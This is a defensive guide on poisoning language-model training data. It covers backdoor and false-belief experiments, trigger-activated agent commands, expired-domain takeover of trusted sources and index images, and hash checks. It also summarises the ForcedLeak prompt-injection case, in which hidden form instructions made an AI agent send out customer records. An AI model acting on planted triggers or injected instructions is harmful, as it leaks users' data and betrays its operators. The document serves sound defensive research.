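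Models seem to need repetition to believe a false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents that asserted 40 false facts. With one document per fact, the model's measured belief rate was 0.08. It rose to 0.28 with 100 documents and only to 0.32 with 500. Because this was further training of an existing model, the counts may differ for a model trained from scratch. Still, the result suggests that one wrong page on wells would do little by itself, while a hundred pages with the same error could matter.

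### Share or count

Graf and colleagues provide another way to test whether count matters more than share. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that praised one company over a rival. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. Their paper gives the inserted text as a share, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can calculate the amounts.

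| Model size (parameters) | Share of inserted text | Amount of inserted text | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 tokens | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 tokens | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million tokens | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million tokens | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

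The top two rows have nearly the same amount of inserted text but a tenfold difference in share, and so do the bottom two. Before instruction tuning (a part of post-training in which the model learns from example answers), the shifts within each pair are close. The amount therefore predicts the initial effect much better than the share does, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. However, these figures are averages over only three pairs of companies.

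Share does matter for some other kinds of harm, such as memorisation, where a model can recite a passage from its training data. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and other test material into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. It found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. For example, a model is more likely to memorise a password that appears once if the dataset is small.

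General quality also depends on share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Doubling the share multiplies the loss by 2^a. Both C and a rose with model size, so larger models were more sensitive. The researchers used larger shares of bad text than those in the backdoor experiments, because they were studying overall damage. Of the experiments here, theirs is the closest to a big source that slowly fills with junk, though real junk is less random.

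The difference probably comes from how much clean text counteracts the bad text. An unusual trigger phrase rarely appears in clean documents, so adding billions of clean documents does little to correct what the model has learned about it. But many accurate pages contradict a false claim about a familiar subject.

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) examined such competition when a developer updates an existing model with new text. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, over 55% of the model's answers changed from the correct fact to the false one, without a broad drop in performance. No bad source could come close to these ratios in a whole web crawl, but a single site might supply most of the text on one narrow subject in a small update. A developer should therefore recalculate each source's size for every update, and watch more closely any source that has few others to contradict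 it.

### What remains after post-training

The last column of the table shows that instruction tuning removed more of the effect from the larger model. When the inserted text made up 0.1% of the training set, Graf and colleagues' smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after tuning, and their largest kept about 14%. If this trend continued, mildly slanted text would pose little risk to the biggest commercial models.

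But a later experiment showed the opposite trend. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% bad text. This text taught the models to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt.

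With one kind of trigger, the smallest model produced the command at least once on 13.1% of the prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With a different kind of trigger, the rates were much lower, from 2.1% to 10.5%, but also rose with model size. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The affected models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

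The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which trend would hold for a given developer. Graf and colleagues measured an average change in a mild preference, while Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if even one of 32 attempts went wrong. The experiments also studied different effects and used different post-training. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size for most of their effects. The largest model that any of these teams trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Until someone repeats the work at a larger scale, it would be unwise to lower a source's rank on the assumption that post-training will remove any harm it causes.

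The experiments also show that there is no single threshold. In one run, Hu and colleagues cut the bad text to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of the prompts. In a run with twenty times as much bad text, the rate was 0.8%, so chance clearly affects such low figures. A few hundred altered pages are enough to take seriously, but a source with fewer than 250 is not necessarily safe. The figure of 250 also applies to the whole dataset, so altered pages on different sites may add up.

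### When the two rankings disagree

Suppose a developer wants to compare two sources in a dataset of one trillion tokens. A geological survey publishes long reports that only its staff can change. A gardening wiki has many short pages that any registered user can edit. For each source, the developer estimates how many pages someone could alter unnoticed between two checks, assuming a stolen staff account at the survey and a badly behaved user on the wiki. All figures are invented.

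| | Geological survey | Gardening wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the dataset | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Average length | 50,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Share of the dataset | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Pages someone could alter | 100 | 2,000 |
| Text on those pages | 5 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Share of the dataset on those pages | 0.0005% | 0.0001% |

The survey ranks first by share. It is ten times as large as the wiki, and still five times as large when the maintainer counts only the text on pages that someone could alter. The wiki ranks first by number of altered pages, with 2,000 to the survey's 100. The wiki's total is well above the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, while the survey's is below.

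The two rankings suit different kinds of harm. The wiki needs closer attention if the main worry is a hidden behaviour, but the survey matters more if the worry is a gradual loss of quality, because the model gets more of its text from there. Averaging the two ranks could leave a source in the middle of the list even though it is near the top for one kind of harm, so it is better to keep both lists and watch the top sources on each.

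Weights can narrow the gap, because if the developer includes each of the survey's reports four times, the model trains on 400 copies of 100 altered reports. Nobody has shown that four copies of one page have the same effect as four different pages. But Graf and colleagues took all the inserted text in each experiment from 40 short passages and trained their models on those passages many times, so repeating a small amount of text can have an effect. It is therefore more cautious to count all 400 copies than only the 100 different reports.

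### Text that is in the archive but not in the model

These rankings assume that a source's text reaches the model, which isn't always true. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, is an audit of propaganda in Common Crawl. It covers the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites that use AI to produce articles. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

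That is 160 times the number of documents in the smallest successful test by Souly and colleagues, but the comparison is not very informative. Souly and colleagues wrote every document to teach the same simple behaviour and put all of them into the training set. The Pravda pages cover many subjects, and a developer's filters may remove most of them.

The DFRLab researchers tested whether such text had reached a model, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original words. It reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

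The researchers then tried text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence campaign. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its "Reliable Russian News" site during 2023, but the model reproduced none of the text they tested. The number of archived pages from a site was therefore a poor predictor of whether the model could reproduce its text. The test can't settle the question for Pravda, because the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

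Recitation is also an imperfect test of influence. A model that can recite the RT article almost certainly trained on it, perhaps from copies on other sites, but it might still describe the claims as false when asked about them. A model that can't recite a text may still have trained on it, since memorisation depends on how often a passage appears. The experiments on planted behaviour measured what the models did, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but its audit didn't test for that.

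A site's design can keep its text out of the training data. The audit also covered Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many of its sites load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages contain no article. Press releases on the network's domains load as ordinary text, and the Llama model could reproduce one almost exactly. A maintainer should check what remains of a source in the finished dataset before ranking it, because page counts from the raw crawl can be far too high.

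### A source with a measured effect

Researchers have measured both how much Chinese state media appears in training data and how it affects models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or an official app had distributed. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

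Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a ranking by domain would have missed most of this text. A maintainer can correct for this by searching the dataset for copies of an important source's text and counting them toward that source's size, whatever domain they are on.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, further training on Chinese documents and then standard post-training in English. After it had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a smaller effect in the same direction, so training on Chinese text in general doesn't fully explain the result. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and the same number of articles would probably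 have less effect on a model that had seen a lot.

The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested whether those models could complete distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they probably trained on such articles too. Waight and colleagues believe that any influence so far has been unintentional. For a maintainer, this means a large and steady publisher can shift a model's answers without a break-in, a change of owner or any plan to influence AI.

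### Drawing up the list

A developer can start from the finished dataset, after filtering and weighting, and count each source's pages and tokens by language and topic, including copies on other domains. The maintainer then adds the two estimates of how many pages someone could alter, and notes any other dataset or quality classifier that depends on the source. These figures can be used to rank the sources in two lists, one by share of the dataset and one by number of alterable pages. A source that many other datasets depend on should move up both lists, since one bad change there would spread to all of them.

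Wikipedia shows why the second list is necessary, because it has dropped far down the list by share but still belongs near the top of the second. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in a snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for an early OLMo model, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that someone could change up to 0.27% of the whole dataset through Wikipedia alone. In the main *Olmo 3* mix, Wikipedia's share is only 0.04%, so the same estimate gives about 0.003%. But 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in that mix is still about 160 million tokens, nearly 400 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

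The county's page on wells would be near the bottom of both lists, and checking it every few months is probably enough. It would need more attention if the developer built a small dataset on drinking water and the county supplied a tenth of the pages. Because the ranks depend on the dataset, the maintainer has to redo them whenever the mix of sources or their weights change.

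## Checking whether a trusted domain has changed hands

For each source near the top of either list, the maintainer should first check whether the organisation that earned the trust still controls the domain. It usually does, but if it has given up the domain, a betting company or a publisher of machine-written articles may now control it and may have kept the old logo.

### How a domain passes to a new holder

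An organisation leases its domain through a registrar, a company that sells registrations. The registrar passes the details to a registry, which keeps the master list for one ending, such as ".org". Anyone can look up a domain's registration record, which normally gives the day the current lease began (the creation date) and the day it expires.

*Echoes of the Past*, a paper by Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues from a February 2026 workshop on web security, describes what usually happens when a holder stops paying for a domain. For most general endings, including ".com" and ".org", the holder has about 30 to 45 days after expiry to renew without penalty. The holder can still recover the name during a 30-day redemption period, which is followed by five days of "pending delete". Anyone can then register the name, about 65 to 80 days after it expired. Countries set their own rules for endings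 such as ".uk" and ".de", and the periods vary widely.

Specialist firms compete for popular domain names and sometimes re-register one within a second of its release. Silver's *Own a Piece of History* describes several firms waiting to register CambridgeAnalytica.org, the former site of the political consultancy at the centre of a Facebook data scandal. The firm that succeeded would auction the name.

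A holder can also sell a domain at any time. The lease continues under the buyer, and the creation date stays the same. A neglected name may also keep its old creation date if it changes hands before it is deleted. According to Tactical Tech, an organisation that teaches people how to investigate websites, the auction service DropCatch sells names that are about to expire as well as deleted ones.

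### Why trust stays with the name

When a domain lapses or is sold, the trust other people have placed in its name remains. Every school, newspaper and state agency that links to the county's site would have to notice the change and edit its own page. Until they do, a new owner keeps the old owner's crawl allowance. Muzammil and colleagues point out that no standard exists for alerting people when a domain changes owners.

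One example is netdna-ssl.com, which used to deliver style sheets and program code for many other websites. It expired in July 2025, and its new holder redirects visitors to a site for unauthorised downloads from a social network. Computers on the networks researchers observed still looked up thousands of addresses under the old name.

An allowlist entry can also outlast the domain's registration, as the software company Salesforce learned in July 2025. Its Agentforce product lets businesses run AI agents on their customer records, and an allowlist limited where those agents could send data. Researchers at Noma Security registered an expired domain on the list for $5, according to BeyondMachines. They showed that hidden instructions in a customer enquiry form could make an agent send customer records to an outside server, and that the allowlist would accept the expired domain as a trusted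 destination. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw, which the researchers named ForcedLeak. After Noma reported the problem, Salesforce regained the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

ForcedLeak was a failure to control an AI agent's output, not its training data. But a training allowlist can fail for the same reason, because it also lists domain names and keeps accepting them after their registrations lapse.

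### Expired domains in published indexes

When a domain changes hands, an index of URLs is affected more than a snapshot, because every later download from the index gets whatever the new holder serves at that domain. Split-view poisoning depends on this.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many listed images were on domains that had expired. They considered a domain expired if the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns site names into server addresses, had no record of it. To rule out temporary faults, they looked up each domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar listed it for sale in August 2022, and excluded domains that a speculator already held.

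The original study covered ten indexes. The version published in 2024 added three from 2023, so its table has thirteen rows although the text still refers to ten. Seven of the rows are below.

| Index | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
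| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |

Older indexes generally had more images on expired domains, because more registrations had lapsed since their makers compiled them. COYO-700M was an exception. On 30 August 2022, the day it came out, the researchers found that a buyer with $1,000 could have taken over the domains of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, so some domains had expired before anyone could download the index.

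At July 2023 prices, registering enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 images, roughly forty times as many as the researchers altered in their private training test. Many of those images might be useless for any particular attack, though. Prices and the domains' shares of the datasets have probably changed since.

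An expired domain can harm a dataset only if people still download from the index. To find out whether they did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten indexes and, from August 2022, recorded every request. They counted a download when a single network address met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of an index's images on their domains, including some from all six, and at least half of its requests had to be for that index. By this strict count, people downloaded the indexes more than 800 times during the study. (The paper gives the length of the study as six months in one place and twelve in another.)

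The researchers' servers answered every image request with a "not found" error rather than altered content. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to an owner who had lost it by accident. Nobody contacted the researchers, and they found no evidence that anyone had already carried out such an attack.

### What new owners have done with old names

Journalists have documented many cases in which someone revived a trusted site under its old name. The table compares five of them.

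| Site | What happened to the original | How the name became available | What the new owner published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) | Closed in 2015 | Yahoo sold it in 2024 | AI articles under former writers' names |
| WECB, Emerson College's radio station | Moved to another domain | A payment lapsed in autumn 2023 | Invented interviews and false stories |
| Ashland Daily Tidings | Closed in January 2023 | The domain went inactive in 2023 | Rewritten local news under stolen names |
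| Southwest Journal | Closed at the end of 2020 | The publishers stopped paying | Articles written for search engines |
| Cambridge Analytica | Closed in 2018 | The registration lapsed | A copy of the old site with adverts, later AI articles |

The buyer of the Apple blog TUAW got its name but not its archive, according to an Engadget report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* describes how the buyer made a substitute by running the blog's old articles through a summarising tool. The buyer also listed dozens of former staff with AI-generated portraits. Christina Warren, who had left the blog 15 years earlier, found her name on more than 1,500 articles.

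Rewritten archives make it harder for a developer to keep a site's old articles and reject the new ones, because a page may carry a date from before the sale even though its text is new. The crawler's capture date is more reliable because the site's owner can't change it.

The revived Ashland Daily Tidings, originally an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, looked more like a working local paper. *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* (Haas, 2024) found that it listed eight contributors, including real journalists who knew nothing about it. One was a British writer who had been to Oregon once, on holiday. A former Tidings editor who now runs a rival local news site recognised his reporters' stories in the revived Tidings, slightly reworded.

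Emerson College's student radio station lost the domain WECB.fm after a brief lapse in payment and had to move to WECB.live. Dupré reports in *Scammers Stole the Website for Emerson College's Student Radio Station* that the new holder used an old station logo, the college's correct address and telephone number, and a link to the real broadcast. A University of Oregon professor showed a class one of the fake site's articles as an example of student journalism. Google ranked the fake site above the real one until Dupré asked about it, then removed it from search results within a day. Google told Dupré that its systems "detect and consider domain ownership changes", but they either missed this change or gave it too little weight.

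The Cambridge Analytica name has been used at least twice since the company closed. In 2023, Tactical Tech found a partial copy of the company's old site with unrelated adverts inserted. By July 2026, the domain hosted CA Privacy Watch, a site with articles on privacy, AI and popular psychology. In *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, Dupré (2026) found extensive plagiarism and at least one invented writer on the site.

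The new owners of all these sites seem to have wanted advertising income or search traffic. Haas found adverts from several large networks on the Ashland site, and Slashdot's *iLounge and the Unofficial Apple Weblog Are Back* cites reports that a web advertising company was behind the new TUAW. None of these cases shows an attempt to influence AI training data. But a crawler can still collect the articles, and a quality classifier can't identify their authors.

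Some operators do this on a large scale. The Southwest Journal's new owner, a businessman in Serbia, told Twin Cities Business in 2023 that his company had more than 1,300 websites and produced articles with AI, which people then corrected (*Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*). Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises a WIRED investigation that found one entrepreneur in Serbia running over 2,000 such sites, including the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily's site and an official Vatican website.

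Others buy publications outright, so the domain never lapses. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on their sites. In 2025, the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month. It stopped publishing in September 2026, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026).

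### How common re-registration is

A more recent study of lapsed domains, by Muzammil and colleagues, covers far more names than the study of image indexes did. Working with the network company Infoblox, they tracked registrations for 32 days in July and August 2025 and searched older records for earlier registrations of the same names. They found 1.5 million re-registrations, an average of about 46,600 a day. Over 210,000 of these names had already lapsed and been registered again at least twice.

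Infoblox's customers, which are businesses and other large organisations, looked up 66,000 of the re-registered domains during the study. The researchers classified 13.9% of those as malicious, using threat lists and a program that analyses a site's text, code and appearance. The program found 3,841 malicious sites that were not on the threat lists, and 3,039 of them were gambling sites. One domain that had belonged to a local golf club since 1998 now offers a slot-machine app.

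Another domain, first registered in 2023, was the official site of a scientific conference and now also hosts gambling. This matters to developers who allowlist academic sites, because conference organisers have little reason to keep paying for a domain once the meeting is over.

The other 86.1% are not necessarily suitable for training, because the program checks for threats to visitors, such as scams, and treats blogs and educational sites as low risk. It could well classify a site full of invented interviews, like the one at WECB.fm, as benign. The percentages also describe domains that office computers look up, which may differ from a developer's sources. The study counts only domains whose registrations lapsed, so it does not include sales like TUAW's.

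### Comparing dates

The quickest check on a source is to compare its domain's creation date with the date of the evidence for trusting it. Suppose the county's domain was created in 2004 and the maintainer's evidence is from 12 March 2026. The same registration has then been in place since 2004. If a later lookup gives a creation date of 3 June 2026, the old registration ended and someone registered the name again. The March evidence can't support anything the site has published since 3 June, unless the maintainer confirms that the county itself re-registered the name.

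A developer who downloads from an index can automate the same comparison and skip any address whose domain has a creation date later than the day the dataset's maker collected that address. The index's release date is too late to use, as COYO-700M shows, because a domain that changed hands while the makers were still collecting would pass the check.

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (May 2026) uses a more thorough version of this check to find links that have outlasted the domain registration they were meant for. It divides a domain's history into registration periods using two kinds of evidence. A DNS record for a given day shows that the domain was registered that day, and a creation date in the registration record marks the start of a new period, even if the domain had seemed to be continuously registered. The study then finds the period in which each link was made and checks whether that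 period has ended. A maintainer could test each allowlist entry in the same way, using the date it was added.

Researchers have made 149 million successful lookups of registration records since 2023, covering 113 million domains, so these lookups can be automated. But some records are incomplete. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.52 million malicious domains and found no readable creation date for about 10.1% of them. Trusted sites may have better records, but a maintainer should always treat a missing date as unknown rather than as a pass.

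### Watching for a lapse

A maintainer can sometimes notice that a domain has lapsed before it gets a new owner. For most general endings, the redemption and pending-delete stages last a total of 35 days, and the registration record should show the domain's status during that time. A maintainer who checks the record monthly should therefore see the lapse at least once before anyone else can register the name. This also leaves time to warn an owner who has forgotten to pay. National endings may allow less time, so important sources that use them need more frequent checks.

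DNS lookups are less informative but quick enough to run on a whole crawl. Carlini and colleagues limited themselves to 500 lookups a second. At that rate, checking the 34.2 million domains in Common Crawl's latest crawl would take about 19 hours. A failed lookup is worth repeating, because it may mean either that the registration has lapsed or that the site has a temporary fault. A successful lookup doesn't prove that a domain has kept the same owner, because a domain that lapsed and was then registered by someone else works normally again.

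It is therefore useful to keep the results of each pass and look for changes. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a system for building allowlists of trustworthy but rarely visited sites, compares its two latest crawls. It removes a domain if its name servers (the machines that answer DNS questions about it) have changed or disappeared. It also removes sites that used an expired certificate at any point or were "parked" (showing only adverts and links to other sites) in either crawl.

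These rules suit a short allowlist whose maker would rather lose a good site than keep a doubtful one. They are too strict for training data, because the county could lose its place by moving to a new hosting company. A developer can use the same signs as a reason to review the site instead of removing it automatically. *DomainDynamics* (2024) tracks a domain's risk over time using changes in its registration, DNS and certificates. For instance, it counts how many different registrars and creation dates the domain has had, and measures the time between updates. A new registrar, new name servers and a new host within the same two weeks deserve more attention than any one change alone.

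### Certificates and hosting

A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm that a server is entitled to use a site's name. Public logs record new certificates, so a maintainer can set an alert for any that name a trusted domain. *DarkDNS* (2024) used these logs to find newly registered domains, then checked their hosting and DNS every ten minutes for the first 48 hours. The method can't detect a domain that has no certificate.

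Most alerts about new certificates will be false alarms, because honest sites renew their certificates regularly. An old certificate that is still valid is also weak evidence that a domain hasn't changed hands. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) moved test domains off their hosting platforms and tracked the old certificates. Nobody revoked them, so they stayed valid until they expired, and the public logs showed no sign of the move.

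A new owner can also easily get a new certificate. Carlini and colleagues got a free one from Let's Encrypt for every expired domain they bought. A secure connection therefore shows only that the server's operator controls the domain now, and is not evidence that the original organisation is still there.

Hosting records are also ambiguous on their own, but they can support other evidence. Tactical Tech's investigation of cambridgeanalytica.org, published in February 2024, shows how to combine these clues using only free tools.

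| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2014 to mid-2019 | The Internet Archive repeatedly saved copies of the site |
| 28 August 2019 | Last hosting record linked to the original owner |
| 21 June 2020 | Creation date of the current registration |
| 31 May 2021 | The site appears on a server owned by a Japanese company |
| October 2023 | Old text, some broken links and an advert in Japanese |

The creation date showed that the registration was newer than the site, but Cambridge Analytica could have re-registered the name itself. Other evidence made that unlikely. An older registration record listed the company's former chief executive, while in the current one the owner's name was hidden and the registrar was DropCatch. The server also hosted more than 360 other sites. Tactical Tech concluded that the new owner was different and most likely unrelated to the old one.

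### Changes of topic and people

When the new owner doesn't try to imitate the old site, the text is the clearest sign of the change. The Southwest Journal covered Minneapolis neighbourhoods for 31 years, and then its site published a guide to handling raw chicken and a list of popular bitcoin casino games. A program can detect such a change by comparing the topics and languages of pages from before and after a given date. Honest sites sometimes change topics or languages too, so a person should check the results.

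This check would probably have missed the two most careful imitations, because the Ashland site still covered Oregon and WECB.fm still published articles about music. They were exposed when Haas tracked down the contributors listed on the Ashland site and a student in Oregon noticed that WECB seemed to have two websites.

For an important source, the maintainer can do as Haas did and ask one or two of the site's named contributors whether they work there, using contact details found elsewhere. Telephoning the organisation also works well. Even the number on the fake WECB site belonged to the real college, so a call would have revealed the problem.

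The maintainer should save copies of the pages before contacting anyone, because much of the evidence may be gone a week later. More than half of the Ashland contributors disappeared from the site once Haas began asking about them. Futurism reports that Warren's name on the TUAW articles became "Christina" and later "Mary Brown" after journalists contacted the companies involved. Brown Brothers Media began deleting large amounts of content when Dupré and Christian asked questions.

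### What privacy and private sales hide

Registration records now rarely name a domain's holder. Tactical Tech explains that European data protection law has led registrars to withhold personal details, and that many registrars also offer to list a proxy's contact details instead of the holder's. So a maintainer can often see that a registration is new but not who holds it.

Muzammil and colleagues had the same difficulty, so they assumed that a domain registered again after expiry had a new holder. Long grace periods make it unlikely that someone would lose a domain by accident and then re-register it. The assumption is reasonable for a count of more than a million domains, but when checking a single source it is better to ask the original holder whether they still control the domain.

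A site's own account of its ownership may be false. According to the revived Ashland site, Difference Media bought it in 2021. An official of Difference Media, a company that promotes Christian music, told Haas that the company owned no newspapers. The date was also impossible, because the paper's real owner still held it in 2021.

Private sales are harder to detect than lapses. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* acknowledges that its data can't show a sale or transfer that happens without a new registration. If a buyer takes over the whole company that publishes a site, the domain's registration record could stay the same even without privacy protection, because the company is still the registered holder. The name servers and certificates may not change either.

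Buyers sometimes announce a purchase. Brown Brothers Media issued a press release in 2025 when it bought the marketing site DMNews, and TUAW's new owner described its purchase on the site. So as well as checking the technical records, the maintainer should search for news about each important source and read its "about" page. If the buyer doesn't announce the purchase and keeps the same hosting, the only sign may be a gradual change in what the site publishes.

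### Acting when a source closes or moves

A maintainer can often act before a domain changes hands, because news of a closure is usually public. The Southwest Journal had been closed for about two years when its Serbian owner acquired the domain, by his account only days before a reporter contacted him in February 2023. TUAW had been closed for nine years when Yahoo sold its name. A maintainer who ends an allowlist entry on the day a publication closes loses no new articles, and any later owner has to qualify for a separate entry. The old articles may be available from a safer source. The Southwest Journal's publishers gave their files to the county library, which was one reason they did not keep the domain.

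Organisations also abandon domains when they move. The Washington News-Reporter, a newspaper in Georgia, merged with two others and took a new domain. Its old domain then filled with articles about green tea and engagement rings. If the county health department moves its pages to a new address, the maintainer should close the old entry the same day and ask whether the county plans to keep paying for the old name. If the county lets the name lapse, the next holder will get the old links and any email addresses under that name.

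## Checking that downloaded content matches what was approved

A maintainer can check who holds a domain to learn who could have changed the files on it, but this doesn't show whether anyone did. A dataset index allows a more direct test, because its maker saw each file before publishing the index and can give users a way to tell whether they received the same file.

### How the test works

Carlini and colleagues proposed this defence in the paper that described split-view poisoning. When the maker approves a file, they compute its cryptographic hash and publish it in the index beside the address and caption. The user downloads the file, computes its hash again and drops the file if the two hashes differ.

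In symbols, let x be the file that the maker approved, x′ the file that the user receives from the same address, and H the hash function. The maker publishes h = H(x), and the user keeps x′ only if

H(x′) = h

Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same code, so if a stranger buys an expired domain and serves altered pictures from it, those pictures will fail the check.

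### What a strict check costs

The test also rejects files that have changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens using CC-3M (Conceptual Captions), a 2018 index of captioned images. They had the original files from that year and downloaded files from the same addresses again in 2023.

| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
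| Online, but the hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online, and the hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who applied the test strictly in 2023 would have dropped 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, or 62%. If files changed and disappeared at a steady rate over the five years, the index lost about 20% of its remaining matches each year. Two measurements aren't enough to establish whether the rate was steady, but the check probably discards far fewer images for someone who downloads an index soon after it comes out.

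Losing that much data may be tolerable for a very large index. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the image-and-text forerunner of DCLM, trained models on random subsets of a large pool of captioned images. The size of the subset had little effect until only a small fraction of the pool was left. The total amount of training was fixed, so models with fewer images trained on each one more often.

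However, a hash check doesn't remove images at random. It probably removes more from busy sites that regularly recompress their pictures than from sites that nobody has updated for years. A small dataset on a specialist subject may also have no images to spare.

Dead links are a separate problem. Gadre and colleagues tried to download images from about 40 billion addresses found in crawls made between 2014 and 2022, and got 16.8 billion. A hash can't bring back a missing file, but it makes it safe to accept a copy from somewhere else, such as a colleague or a web archive, because a file with the right hash is the approved file.

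### Why most changes are innocent

Websites often resize, crop or recompress their images, or replace them with sharper versions. Any of these changes gives the file a new hash.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks by searching for domains that had changed their images and changed owners since the index came out. They began with CC-3M domains that hosted more than ten of its images. When they compared the images by appearance, only one domain met both conditions. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advert. Comparing exact hashes added two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed, but the original owners still held the domains and had only re-encoded the images.

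This is good but not conclusive evidence that nearly all of the 1.8 million changes were not malicious. The search left out domains with ten or fewer images, and it couldn't detect an intruder who altered images on a site whose ownership hadn't changed.

The researchers also searched LAION-400M. Nobody had saved its original image files, so they compared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each image. By this measure, 175 million images had changed about five months after the index's release, and 183 million after nine months. The count hardly grew after five months, so some of the early differences may come from how each download processed the images. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that seemed malicious.

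### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little or not at all when a picture changes slightly. One simple kind shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, giving 64 yes-or-no answers. Recompressing the picture might change two or three of these answers, while a completely different picture would change about half.

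The user then accepts a file if

D(P(x), P(x′)) ≤ t

where P is the perceptual hash, D is the number of answers that differ, and t is a limit that the user chooses. A higher limit saves more good images but also lets in more wrong ones. The documentation for ImageHash on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, helps users judge this. It groups pictures that have identical codes, using 7,441 icons and 109,259 artworks, so that users can see which ones each method fails to tell apart.

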